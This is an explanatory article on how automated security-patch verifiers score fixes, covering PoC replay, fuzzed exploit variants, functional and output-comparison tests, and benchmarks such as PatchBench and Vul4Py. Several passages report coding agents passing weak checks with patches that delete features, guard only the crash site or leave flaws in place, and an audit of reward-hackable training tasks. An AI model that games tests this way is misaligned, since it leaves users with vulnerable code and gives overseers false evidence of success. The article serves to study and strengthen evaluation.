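# How automated vulnerability fixes are scored: functional tests, hidden security tests and patch-minimality checks

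## What a check on a security fix has to decide

Automated vulnerability repair uses software to fix security holes in other software. *SoK* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 64 repair tools, divides the work into three steps: analysing the vulnerability, generating a patch and validating the patch. Agents built on large language models increasingly carry out the first two. The third is usually done by a verifier, an automatic procedure that takes the patched program and returns a pass, a fail or a score. Researchers rank agents by these verdicts and developers can train models on them, so a verifier that accepts bad patches distorts the rankings and any training that uses its verdicts.

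### Vulnerabilities, patches and agents

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is an international effort to catalogue publicly disclosed vulnerabilities. Its *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to damage the component's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The program gives each catalogued vulnerability an identifier, the CVE ID, and a CVE record that describes it. According to the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), the purpose is to let different parties be confident that they mean the same vulnerability. A short description and a few links are enough for that purpose, but not for testing a repair.

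A patch is a change to a program's source code. A coding agent is a language model that uses software called an agent harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, to read files, run commands and edit code.

A proof of concept (PoC) is an input or script that triggers the reported vulnerability. For memory errors, a common kind of flaw in C and C++, testers pair the PoC with a sanitizer, extra checking code that the compiler builds into the program. One sanitizer, AddressSanitizer, adds a check before every memory access and, when an access is invalid, reports the crash stack, the list of functions active at that moment (Pearce, Tan and colleagues, 2021, *Examining Zero-Shot Vulnerability Repair with Large Language Models*). A sanitizer only catches errors in code that runs, so testers need the PoC to trigger the flaw.

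The crash stack can point to the wrong place. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from mruby, an implementation of the Ruby language. The compiler packed function arguments incorrectly, and the program crashed later, in the virtual machine that ran the compiled code. An agent added a check at the crash site, which stopped the reported crash, but the compiler still packed arguments incorrectly.

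### Five patches for one file server

A small, invented file server, modelled on an introductory example in *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026), shares one folder. It has two handlers, which are functions that answer requests from users. The download handler sends a whole file, and the preview handler sends only the first lines.

```python
SHARED = "/srv/shared"

def download(name):
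    return send_file(os.path.join(SHARED, name))

def preview(name):
    return send_first_lines(os.path.join(SHARED, name))
```

Both handlers build a file path from whatever name the user sends. In a path, `..` means the parent folder, so a request to download `../../etc/passwd` reads a file outside the shared folder and returns the machine's list of user accounts. This flaw is called path traversal. Suppose the bug report contains only this request to the download handler as its PoC, and five candidate patches are submitted.

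| Patch | What it changes | Attacks that still work | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both handlers refuse any name containing `../` | Absolute paths such as `/etc/passwd`, through either handler | Almost nothing |
| B | The download handler refuses every request | Everything, through preview | Downloads are gone |
| C | The download handler works out where the path really leads and refuses it if that lies outside the folder | Everything, through preview | Nothing |
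| D | Both handlers call one short function that makes the same check as C | None | Nothing |
| E | Same as D, plus a rewrite of the whole module | None, if the rewrite is sound | Nothing, if the rewrite is sound |

Patch A fails because of a detail of Python: when the second part of a joined path is absolute, `os.path.join` throws the first part away. Only D is both correct and small. Its core is a few lines:

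```python
def safe_path(name):
    path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(SHARED, name))
    if os.path.commonpath([SHARED, path]) != SHARED:
        raise PermissionError("outside the shared folder")
    return path
```

All five patches stop the reported request, so a verifier that only replays the PoC passes all five. A test of an ordinary download rules out B. An attack with an absolute path rules out A, and an attack on the preview handler rules out C. Separating D from E requires a minimality check, which tests whether a patch changes more than the fix requires.

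### From repository to verdict

Before an agent can start, someone has to turn a vulnerability into a runnable task. Pearce and colleagues did this by hand for 12 vulnerabilities in three open-source C libraries. For each one, they found the commit in which the maintainers fixed the flaw and went back one commit, to the last vulnerable version. They then located a PoC, built the program with the right sanitizer, and worked out how to run the project's regression suite, the tests it had before the fix.

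*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the job with several agents, which turn a CVE record into a container, a reference patch (the fix that the benchmark treats as correct) and two test files, one for function and one for the vulnerability. Scripts then check that the vulnerability test fails and the functional test passes on the unpatched program, and that both pass with the reference patch in place. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apply a similar rule to each task in CWE-bench.

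The rule is necessary but fairly weak. It establishes only that the tests can distinguish the vulnerable program from the one with the reference patch. For the file server, a security test that merely replays `../../etc/passwd` satisfies the rule, because the original server fails the test and D passes it. A and C would also pass this test.

Benchmarks differ a good deal in what they give the agent. Shen and colleagues supply the repository, the PoC, the sanitizer's report and the build commands. In CWE-bench, the agent gets the repository and a description of the system and its threat model, and has an hour to find the weakness and work out how many places contain it.

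When the agent submits or runs out of time, the verifier takes the final source code, builds the program, and runs the attacks and the functional tests. For a memory error, the verifier can use the sanitizer to detect whether the attack still works. The file server never crashes, so the verifier has to check whether the reply contains text from outside the shared folder.

When an attack has no effect, the program may have blocked it or may never have started. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies each attack as reproduced, blocked or inconclusive. Build failures and timeouts count as inconclusive, because otherwise a patch that breaks the build would appear to block every attack.

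CWE-bench, PatchBench and CVE-Factory require a patch to pass both the security checks and the functional checks, though there are other ways to combine them. None of the three includes a minimality check in its scoring rule, so D and E would receive the same verdict.

### Why a blocked attack proves less than a successful one

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call offensive success "self-certifying". If the file server returns the list of user accounts, the attack worked, and no further check is needed. A repair has to work against every input an attacker could send, but a test run checks only the inputs it includes.

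When an attack crashes a program, the verifier must still check that the intended vulnerability caused the crash, since a crash proves only that some flaw exists. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, covers training models to reproduce known vulnerabilities and points out that a complex C or C++ project can crash in dozens of ways. Matching a crash to a known flaw is still far easier than showing that no attack remains.

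Security repair also starts with less evidence than ordinary bug fixing. Hu and colleagues note that general program repair tools often receive a set of passing and failing tests, while vulnerability repair tools often receive a single exploit.

Human maintainers make this mistake too. Iranmanesh and colleagues describe the case of plexus-utils, a Java library widely used by projects that build with Maven. The library unpacked archives without checking where the files went, so an archive entry named `../escape.txt` landed outside the target folder. In 2016 the project added a check that the full path of each entry started with the full path of the target folder. That stopped the reported attack and every longer chain of `../` that led above the folder. But the check only compared characters, and the path `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f` starts with `/tmp/x/target`. An attacker could still write into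 any neighbouring folder whose name began with the target's name. The maintainers fixed this in 2025 by comparing against the folder's path plus a separator.

The 2016 fix addressed the right cause in the right place, and it would have passed a replay of the reported attack. Patch D avoids the mistake because `commonpath` compares paths folder by folder; it would have the same hole if it used `startswith` instead. The case also shows that a reference patch can be wrong, since a verifier that used the 2016 fix as its standard would have treated an incomplete repair as correct.

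Functional tests have the opposite weakness. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent that had to repair code that passed user input to a shell, the program that runs operating-system commands. The patch added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. It passed because the tests used only benign inputs, which the program should handle normally and which do not trigger the vulnerability.

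Most serious verifiers therefore hide some tests, so the agent can't see or run them while it works. An agent that has the PoC can replay it after every edit, and will seldom submit a patch that fails it. The three best agents in the PatchBench evaluation blocked the supplied PoC in more than 97% of tasks, but solved fewer than 60% when their patches also had to block PoC variants (different inputs that trigger the same flaw) and pass functional checks. Iranmanesh and colleagues call this problem oracle reuse, which means using the same evidence to guide a patch and then to judge it. They use one set of attacks to develop a patch and a strictly separate set to score it.

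A hidden test can still misjudge patches. If it is as narrow as the PoC, it produces false accepts, which are wrong patches that pass. It can also require something that no agent could have guessed, which leads to false rejects, correct patches that fail. For example, a hidden test for the file server that required one particular error message would fail a version of D that refused the attack with a different message. To limit such cases, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues require that an agent be able to infer every graded behaviour from its instructions.

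### Plausible and correct patches

Program-repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes the available tests, whether or not it is correct. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the published patches of three repair tools and found a wide gap between plausibility and correctness. One of the tools, GenProg, searches through modified versions of a program and favours those that pass more tests. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in open-source programs.

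Qi and colleagues rebuilt the patched programs and compared their output with the correct output. For 37 of the 55 defects, no reported patch gave the correct output even on the inputs GenProg had used for validation. The other 18 defects had a plausible patch, and two of those had a correct one.

The fall from 55 to 18 came from faulty checking. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, the number a program returns to show whether it finished normally, and not the image. For the PHP language, the test harness (the software that runs the tests) ran the test script with the patched PHP interpreter and discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash. The harness would therefore accept a patch that broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the test script.

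The fall from 18 to 2 came instead from thin test suites. Often only one test exercised a broken feature, so a patch could pass by deleting the feature. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion or an early exit. Some did harm, such as the libtiff patches that removed a faulty integer overflow check and reopened an old vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. To demonstrate the problem, the team built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. Patch B is a Kali patch. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the defects and correct ones for 3, slightly more than GenProg on both counts.

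The team then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again. It found 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. After the team added two more tests, it found none. So the stricter tests eliminated the false accepts but did not get GenProg to find correct repairs.

These figures are not a good estimate of the error rate of today's agents, because GenProg used no knowledge of code beyond the tests, and 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes of behaviour with no bug to fix. But the same weakness in the tests still affects how agents are scored. Pearce and colleagues tried early code-writing language models on 12 real vulnerabilities and counted 8 as repaired because, for each, at least one patched version passed the regression suite and no longer crashed on the PoC. After reading a sample of the passing patches, they suspected that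 most of the successes were unreasonable.

### Benchmark scores and training rewards

A benchmark score counts the attempts that a verifier passes. On CWE-bench, the four leading agents pass between 64.2% and 67.1% of attempts. If the verifier wrongly passed a few more patches from one agent than from another, their order could change, and a company choosing an agent by that order would have no way to notice.

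In reinforcement learning, the check's verdict can serve as the reward. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely in future. If patch B earns the reward, the model learns to switch features off. *MiMo-V2.6* says a verifier that doubles as a reward must be "accurate, deterministic, and cheap". Its developers ruled out a language model as judge because the verdicts it gave on the same PoC varied between runs.

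Wrong verdicts get into training data. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers 873 recorded attempts at general coding tasks, taken from the data that developers had used to fine-tune SWE-agent-LM-32B. In 19.4% of them, the patch passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case described in the bug report. For vulnerabilities, there is often no test to run. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes repair systems that instead reward a patch for its textual similarity to the reference patch, which can lower the score of a correct fix that uses a different approach.

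Large numbers of runnable tasks would ease that shortage. Luo and colleagues used CVE-Factory to build a benchmark of 190 tasks and more than 1,000 training environments. After fine-tuning on recorded solutions, Qwen3-32B's score on the benchmark rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. The same system wrote the tests for training and evaluation, so part of that gain could in principle come from learning patterns specific to that system's tests. But the model also improved about fourfold on PatchEval, a benchmark that security experts built by hand, so such patterns are less likely to explain most of the gain.

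## Hidden security tests: the reported exploit and its variants

The simplest security test replays the proof of concept (PoC) from the bug report against the patched program. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities built around this test. Its verifier applies the agent's patch, compiles the project and runs the PoC. The patch counts as a fix if the project compiles and the sanitizer no longer reports the vulnerability. The verifier runs no other attacks or functional tests.

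Getting a PoC to work takes effort. Lee and colleagues began with 898 candidate vulnerabilities and used language-model agents to build each project, reproduce the crash and prepare a reference patch. All three steps succeeded for 200 of them. Reproducing the crash was the hardest step, with a success rate of 39.4%, even though every candidate came with a sanitizer report. Two of the researchers then inspected the reference patches by hand, partly to remove any that only deleted the vulnerable code. Nobody inspects the patches that agents submit for scoring, so a patch that deletes the vulnerable code passes as long as the project still compiles.

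In 2025, the best agent fixed 34.0% of the tasks by this measure. In 2026, Shen and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol on an enlarged set of 300 tasks, with a budget of $5 per task, and it passed 97.3%. The rise may come partly from the different tasks and partly from models recalling published fixes. Either way, a test that almost every patch passes can no longer rank agents. Shen and colleagues also suspected that many passing patches stopped the crash without removing the flaw.

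The location of the edits gives this suspicion some support. Codex changed a function on the crash stack in 81% of its patches, but this alone is weak evidence because the faulty code is often there. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Wang, Basque and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which roughly 60% of fixes changed a function on the crash stack. Stronger evidence comes from the 92 tasks in which the developers' own fix lay outside the crash stack. In 64% of these, Codex still edited a function on the crash stack, and its patch stopped the PoC. These patches are not necessarily wrong, since a flaw can have more than one valid place for a fix. But they show that an agent can often pass by editing a function on the crash stack, whether or not the fault is there.

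### A guard in the wrong place

The mruby bug mentioned earlier, CVE-2022-1276, shows how such a patch can fail. mruby compiles a Ruby program to bytecode, a compact list of instructions, and runs it on a virtual machine. The compiler and the virtual machine must use the same layout for a function call's arguments. For a call with up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each argument in its own register. For 15 or more, it packs them all into an array and puts the array in a single register. The virtual machine uses the number of arguments to determine which layout the compiler used.

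The compiler got this wrong for assignments that include a keyword argument. The keyword argument and the assigned value take two slots on top of the ordinary arguments, so 13 ordinary arguments make 15 in total, and the compiler should pack them. One line in the compiler set the limit to 13 for this reason, but a later condition used 14, so the compiler left the arguments unpacked. Given a count of 15, the virtual machine treated the first argument as an array and dereferenced it as a pointer. AddressSanitizer reported an out-of-bounds read in the virtual machine, and nothing on the crash stack pointed to the compiler.

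mruby's developers corrected the condition in the compiler. The agent instead added a check to the virtual machine that the first argument really was an array before unpacking it. The PoC, which assigned to a slice of a string, no longer crashed the program.

The flaw remained in two forms. First, several routines in the virtual machine read arguments in the same way, and the agent had guarded only one of them. A similar assignment to a slice of an array still caused an out-of-bounds read, so the patch would have failed a test that used that PoC variant. Second, if the first argument is an array, the agent's check succeeds and the virtual machine unpacks that array as though it held all the arguments. The method then computes an answer from the wrong data without a crash for the sanitizer to report, so only a check of the program's output could catch the error.

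### Building a set of variants

For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities like the one in mruby. They recorded the call stack when the PoC first reached a function that the developers later changed, and again when the program crashed. They kept a vulnerability only if none of the functions the developers changed were on the crash stack. They also preferred cases with little overlap between the two stacks, and required that shared functions make up at most half of all the functions on either stack. PatchBench contains 213 tasks from 32 projects.

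They used fuzzers, programs that generate many inputs and run the target on each one, to get PoC variants. The procedure has four steps.

1. **Fuzz near the PoC.** A directed fuzzer called ConcFuzz starts from the PoC, follows the same path through the program up to some branch, and then diverges. It runs for ten minutes. The inputs stay close to the original attack, where a narrow patch is most likely to fail.
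2. **Fuzz more widely.** The project's usual fuzzer, such as libFuzzer or Honggfuzz, explores other parts of the program for another ten minutes. A lone crashing input is a poor starting point, because some fuzzers stop on it at once and others behave as if they had no input at all. Shen and colleagues therefore first turn the PoC into a small set of up to ten inputs, and they set the fuzzer to continue after a crash.
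3. **Sort the inputs.** After removing duplicates, they run every input on the vulnerable program and on the program with the reference patch. An input joins the crashing corpus, the set of attacks used for scoring, if it causes the reported crash in the vulnerable program but not in the patched one. The original PoC is part of this corpus. Inputs that crash neither program become benign inputs for the functional checks.
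4. **Score the agent's patch.** The verifier runs the agent's version of the program on the whole crashing corpus with the sanitizer switched on. A sanitizer error on any input fails the patch. The program may reject an input or process it correctly, and both count as blocking the attack.

The comparison in the third step keeps unrelated bugs out of the score. A large C project may contain several flaws, and a fuzzer can trigger any of them. An input that triggers an unrelated flaw will normally also crash the program with the reference patch. The comparison discards such inputs, so agents don't fail a task for leaving bugs they weren't asked to fix.

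The same comparison makes the corpus depend on the quality of the reference patch. An attack that gets past an incomplete reference patch succeeds against both versions, so it is discarded too. If the 2016 plexus-utils fix had been the reference, this rule would have discarded the attack on a neighbouring folder, which the fix missed.

Shen and colleagues therefore inspected every reference patch by hand. In one case, a public dataset listed a commit as the fix for a buffer overflow in the graphics library Skia. The commit had only changed how the fuzzer's inputs were interpreted, so the PoC no longer triggered the overflow, but the faulty code was still there. The commit passed the usual before-and-after rule because the PoC crashed the old version and not the new one.

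The directed fuzzer, ConcFuzz, produced most of the attacks. In ten minutes it found a median of 33 new variants per vulnerability, while undirected fuzzing found 4 in the same time. A verifier that relies on undirected fuzzing alone will therefore often have little beyond the original PoC. The ConcFuzz count probably overstates how varied the attacks are, though, because the tool is designed to stay near the original path.

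### How many patches fail on variants

The agents in the PatchBench evaluation received the PoC but not the variants. The table shows the three agents with the best overall results and an older model that did almost as well on the PoC. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent | Stops the supplied PoC | Stops all variants too | PoC-stopping patches that fail on a variant |
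|---|---|---|---|
| Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 33 of 207 |
| OpenHands + GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 36 of 209 |
| Claude Code + Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 47 of 208 |
| OpenHands + GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56 of 205 |

On the PoC alone, these four agents score within two percentage points of one another. Adding the variants lowers the scores and reveals differences that the PoC missed. Almost 12 points then separate the first from the last, and Codex moves from third place to first.

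Shen and colleagues instructed every agent in the prompt to address the root cause, so the instructions do not explain the narrow patches. In a typical one, for the chemistry library RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the write that overflowed it. This protected that array, but other crashing inputs still carried the same bad values into different arrays further on. Such incomplete local checks accounted for 41 of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed a later security or functional check.

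These rates come from vulnerabilities chosen because the crash stack leads away from the fault, so they may be higher than for a typical bug. Wang, Basque and colleagues tested repair tools on 178 C and C++ vulnerabilities without selecting for distance between the crash and the fault. To find variants of each PoC, they ran the fuzzer AFL++ for 12 hours, starting from the PoC, in a mode that keeps only inputs that still crash the program. Codex, with the older GPT-5.2, stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests on 174 vulnerabilities. On 21 of those, or 12%, at least one variant still crashed the patched program.

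For Codex on PatchBench, the corresponding share was 16%. The two experiments differ in the model, the time spent fuzzing and the order of the checks, so the small gap between their results means little. Because the results are similar, selecting hard vulnerabilities does not seem to be the main reason that patches fail on variants.

The 12% may be slightly too high, because some of the 21 patches may have failed on a bug they were never meant to fix. Wang, Basque and colleagues note that fuzzing from a PoC occasionally produces an input that triggers a different bug. Their security check needs no reference patch, which makes it easier to apply to new vulnerabilities, but it has no equivalent of PatchBench's sorting step.

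### Attacks that do not crash the program

Sanitizers are of little use for many flaws in web software, including the file server's path traversal. For these flaws, the verifier needs a script that carries out the attack and a rule for deciding whether it worked.

*VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses 23 vulnerabilities in Python projects, each with a working exploit. Its verifier starts two containers that differ only in the patch and runs the same exploit in both. It records the output, error messages, exit code and running time, and compares them with what a successful attack should produce. A patch passes if the exploit works in the unpatched container and fails in the patched one.

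The developers restrict access to the exploits themselves, but attacks on the kinds of flaw in the benchmark typically work like this:

| Flaw | What the script does | Sign that the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Command injection (CVE-2022-24439) | Supplies a URL with a command hidden in it | The command ran, for example by creating a file |
| Path traversal (CVE-2023-2356) | Asks for a file outside the permitted folder | The reply contains the file's text |
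| Slow text matching (CVE-2021-29063) | Supplies a string that takes extremely long to check | The program gives no answer within a time limit |
| Authentication bypass (CVE-2022-29217) | Presents a forged credential | The program accepts it |

A test for missing access control resembles the last row. The script logs in as an ordinary user, requests something only an administrator may see, and checks whether the program returns it.

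It is harder to define what counts as blocked. Suppose a verifier for the file server places a file with a random marker at `/srv/secret.txt`, just outside the shared folder, and that the download handler returns text. Here are two reasonable tests:

```python
def test_no_leak():
    try:
        reply = download("../secret.txt")
    except Exception:
        return                      # any error counts as blocked
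    assert MARKER not in reply

def test_refusal():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionError):
        download("../secret.txt")
```

The first test passes whenever the secret isn't leaked, even if the patch contains a typing mistake that makes every download crash. The second test fails such a patch because the crash raises a different error from the one the test checks for. But it also fails a correct patch that responds to the attack with a "file not found" page.

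The VulnRepairEval benchmark counts a repair as successful when the exploit stops working. It has no functional tests, so a patch that breaks the attacked feature can pass.

Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vul4Py*, chose something closer to the second. Their benchmark contains 100 Python vulnerabilities, including path traversal, cross-site scripting and resource exhaustion. For each one, they took tests that the project's developers had added or changed with their fix, and reviewed them by hand against three criteria. A test must check behaviour that matters for security, such as whether the program rejects the malicious input, cleans it or raises an error. It must also exercise the code that the fix changed and match the published description of the vulnerability.

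Each test must also fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. The public *Vul4Py* repository includes a script that checks this for every vulnerability before any agent's patch is scored. The verifier then passes a patch only if the patch applies, the functional tests return an accepted result, and the exploit tests finish with exit code 0. A patch that prevents the module from loading will normally fail, because the exploit test never reaches its assertion. In VulnRepairEval, the same patch could look like a successful defence.

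It is hard to get enough of these tests. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *PATCHEVAL*, started with 1,000 vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python. They found public PoCs for 442 and got 192 of them to work, allowing two hours for each. For the other 558, they tried to write an exploit from the published information, with the same time limit, and succeeded 38 times. That left 230 vulnerabilities on which they could test a patch by running it. They succeeded for about 43% of the vulnerabilities with a public PoC and 7% of those without one, so the benchmark over-represents flaws that were already well documented. It probably contains few flaws that need an unusual set-up to reproduce, and results on the 230 may not apply to those.

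PatchEval's verifier first runs the security test on the vulnerable program to confirm that the attack works. It then applies the patch, reruns the security test, and runs the project's unit tests. In one experimental setting, the model receives the results and can try again, so the security test is no longer hidden.

These three benchmarks mostly test patches against attacks that someone published or wrote by hand. Wang, Zhang and colleagues mention reruns with altered attacks, but their headline success rate depends on the original PoC. They call the failure of that PoC "necessary, not sufficient" evidence of a repair. The highest repair rate in their study, 6 of 23, came from DeepSeek V3 working inside SWE-agent, an agent harness. The model tended to filter suspicious input, as Patch A does, instead of changing the program's logic. They observe that this blocked the PoCs without always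 fixing the underlying flaw.

The PatchBench procedure could work for some of these flaws. Once the file server's verifier has planted a marker, it can detect any successful path traversal automatically. It could generate thousands of file names, keep those that leak the marker from the vulnerable server but not from the server with the reference patch, and use them as hidden attacks. Authentication flaws would be harder, because a useful variant may require a different sequence of steps, not just a different string.

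### What passing every attack leaves open

Shen and colleagues point out that fuzzing is not guaranteed to cover every relevant path through the program. The fuzzed inputs also enter through the same test harness as the PoC, so they do not test vulnerable code that can only be reached another way.

Wang, Basque and colleagues measured how often patches that pass such tests fix only the symptom of a bug. Of the 178 Codex patches, 153 stopped the PoC, passed the project's tests and survived all the variants from 12 hours of fuzzing. Three reviewers from a group of eight graduate students with vulnerability research experience then examined each patch. They reproduced the crash, worked out its cause and judged whether the patch repaired that cause or only its symptom. By majority vote, 34 of the 153 patches, or 22%, were symptom fixes. The most common type was a guard at the crash site, as in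 mruby.

To call a patch a symptom fix, the reviewers had to judge that the underlying defect was still there, but they did not have to produce a new attack that got past the patch. The 22% is therefore not necessarily the share of programs that an attacker could still break into. It does suggest that even 12 hours of fuzzing cannot distinguish a repaired defect from one that is only harder to reach.

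The reviewers also found differences between tools that testing with variants had not shown. Kumushi, a repair agent built by Wang, Basque and colleagues, had 23 patches fail on variants, while Codex had 21. Among the 144 vulnerabilities for which both tools' patches passed everything, the reviewers preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and judged the rest equal. The researchers had an interest in the result because they were evaluating their own tool, but they hid the tools' names until the labelling was complete.

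Vul4Py's tests appear more reliable. Bui and colleagues checked 104 patches that had passed both the exploit test and the functional tests, and judged that 98 had the same effect as the developers' fix. A patch can meet that standard without repairing the root cause if the developers' fix didn't repair it either.

### The file server under three security tests

The five patches for the file server show how the verdict depends on which attacks a test includes. The first test below replays only the reported request, `../../etc/passwd`, to the download handler. The second sends that handler more names, including absolute paths such as `/srv/secret.txt` and paths into a neighbouring folder. The third also sends all of these attacks to the preview handler. In all three tests, the verifier checks only whether text from outside the shared folder leaks.

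| Patch | Reported request | More attacks on download | Same attacks on both handlers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refuses `../` in both handlers | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| B: refuses every download | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| C: checks the real path in download only | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| D: checks the real path in both handlers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| E: same as D, plus a rewrite | Pass | Pass | Pass, if the rewrite is sound |

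The second test imitates fuzzing from the PoC reasonably well, and it catches patch A. It passes patch C however long it runs, because a fuzzer that changes only the requested name never calls the preview handler. To catch C, someone has to notice that a second handler contains the same flaw. A test author can learn this from the reference patch, D, which changes both handlers. Vul4Py's requirement that a test exercise the code changed by the fix also encourages testing both, although a test that covers only one handler could arguably satisfy it.

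Adding more attacks to the hidden tests would not catch a sixth patch that made both handlers refuse every request. The patch would block every path traversal but make the file server unusable.

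## Functional tests: whether the program still does its job

If a verifier checks only that attacks fail, the easiest way to pass is often to remove the vulnerable feature, as patch B does. An agent can do this without understanding the flaw.

Agents also remove features from real software to stop an exploit. Shen and colleagues describe an overflow in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic, that happened when the library copied details out of encrypted connections. A repair system called Buttercup deleted the whole block of code that extracted those details, which stopped the PoC from working but also removed the feature.

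Other patches hide the failure. *PatchIsland* (2026) describes a repair system that ran in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a competition organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. One of its patches dealt with a crash during JSON parsing by catching the error at the top level of the program, which stopped the crash but left the parsing fault in place. Of the system's 33 patches for vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted, 1 was plausible but wrong, compared with 10 of its 14 patches for unplanted bugs. Only the planted vulnerabilities came with purpose-built functional tests, which probably explains much of the gap, though the unplanted bugs may also have been harder to fix.

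A verifier can't reject every patch that deletes code, because deletion is sometimes the right fix. When a program frees the same memory twice, removing the second call is a proper fix, and some of the vulnerabilities planted for AIxCC were backdoors that a correct patch deletes. So the verifier has to run the program on ordinary inputs and check the results, which requires a source of inputs and a standard to compare the results with.

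### The project's own tests

A project's regression suite contains inputs and expected results chosen by its developers, and the verifier checks that the tests still pass. The suite can miss damage to features it doesn't test. If the file server's suite tests downloads but not previews, it catches patch B but passes a patch that disables previews.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tried to control for this in a benchmark of 920 C and C++ vulnerabilities. An agent looked for each project's tests and worked out how to build and run them. A human expert then checked that the test script reported an error when a test failed, and that the tests covered the functionality of the vulnerable code. In the first round, the agent got tests working for about 800 of about 1,200 candidate vulnerabilities. The experts rejected 26% of those 800, so even a project with a working test suite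 often lacks useful tests for the vulnerable code.

The tests kept after this review rejected very few patches. In one setting, the agent had to find a vulnerability, write a proof of concept (PoC) and patch the flaw. Codex with GPT-5.4 produced a patch that stopped its own PoC on 66.2% of tasks, and on 65.9% the patch also passed the functional tests. For the other models on the full benchmark, requiring patches to pass these tests lowered the success rate by 0.5 to 2.4 percentage points.

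This is weak evidence that agents rarely break anything, because an agent that failed a check could try again until its budget ran out. Agents also often found a different vulnerability from the one in the benchmark. About two thirds of the successful GPT-5.4 patches did not stop the original PoC, so many of them may have changed code whose test coverage the experts had not checked.

Functional tests can miss damage that manual review finds. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran two repair agents on vulnerabilities from the competition (AIxCC) and had experts read the patches that passed every automatic check, including the functional tests. One patch for libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of images because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels used in colour conversion. Another patch, for commons-compress,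 a Java library that unpacks archives, rewrote relative symbolic links as absolute ones to prevent path traversal, when it should only have checked where the links led.

Functional tests also reveal little about whether a patch fixes the vulnerability. *Why LLMs Fail* (2026) scored model-written security patches from 0 to 1 and found a mean of 0.832 for function and 0.251 for security. The two means are not quite comparable, because a patch could earn partial credit for function but not for security. Still, one would expect this pattern from tests written before anyone knew of the flaw, since the unpatched program would usually pass them too. A patch can also pass every functional test and introduce a new vulnerability.

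### Comparing outputs with a reference-patched program

A verifier can test behaviour that no developer wrote a test for by running the agent's patched program and a correctly patched one on the same inputs and comparing the results. PatchBench does this with the benign inputs left over from its fuzzing. Many of these inputs run through the code that a patch is likely to change, because the directed fuzzer stays close to the PoC's execution path.

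Suppose patch D is the reference for the file server, and one of the benign inputs is a request for `docs/../notes.txt`. The path goes into a subfolder and back out, so the file is still inside the shared folder and D sends it. Patch A refuses any name that contains `../`, so its output differs from D's and it fails. A regression suite probably wouldn't include this unusual but legitimate request.

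PatchBench applies three functional checks, which Shen and colleagues together call semantic validation.

- **Sanitizer regression check.** The verifier runs every benign input on the agent's program with the sanitizer on. Any error fails the patch, because it means that an input which used to be harmless now triggers a memory error.
- **Output-state check.** The verifier compares what the two programs produce. Shen and colleagues modified each fuzzing harness to record the result once the program had processed an input. Depending on the project, this may be a decoded value, a parsed object or the contents of a file.
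- **Unit-test check.** The agent's program must pass every project test that the reference-patched program passes. Tests that fail even with the reference patch do not count.

A program may produce a different result on each run, for example because it records the time, and a naive output-state check would wrongly count this variation as a fault in the patch. The researchers therefore ran the reference-patched program three times on each input and discarded any input whose output varied. Random inputs are also a problem, because many programs reject them immediately and all rejections look alike. The chemistry library RDKit, for instance, requires a particular file format, so a script wraps the fuzzer's bytes in the smallest valid file before the comparison.

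The table shows the share of the 213 PatchBench tasks that each agent passed. To count in the last column, a patch must also block the PoC and all its variants.

| Agent | Sanitizer regression | Output state | Unit tests | All three | All three, plus security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex + GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 80.3% | 89.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands + GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 79.8% | 84.0% | 70.0% | 58.2% |
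| Claude Code + Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 78.9% | 83.1% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands + GPT-5 | 93.9% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 56.8% | 42.3% |
| RoboDuck | 81.2% | 60.6% | 68.5% | 51.6% | 29.6% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 95.7% | 75.5% | 79.9% | 63.4% | 45.3% |

Patches seldom cause new memory errors on benign inputs. They change the program's results much more often, even when the strongest agents write them. In one task, the 3D-model library assimp skipped an invalid face of a model without advancing its counter, which later led to an overflow. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which removed the overflow but made the library return a different number of faces than the version with the reference patch.

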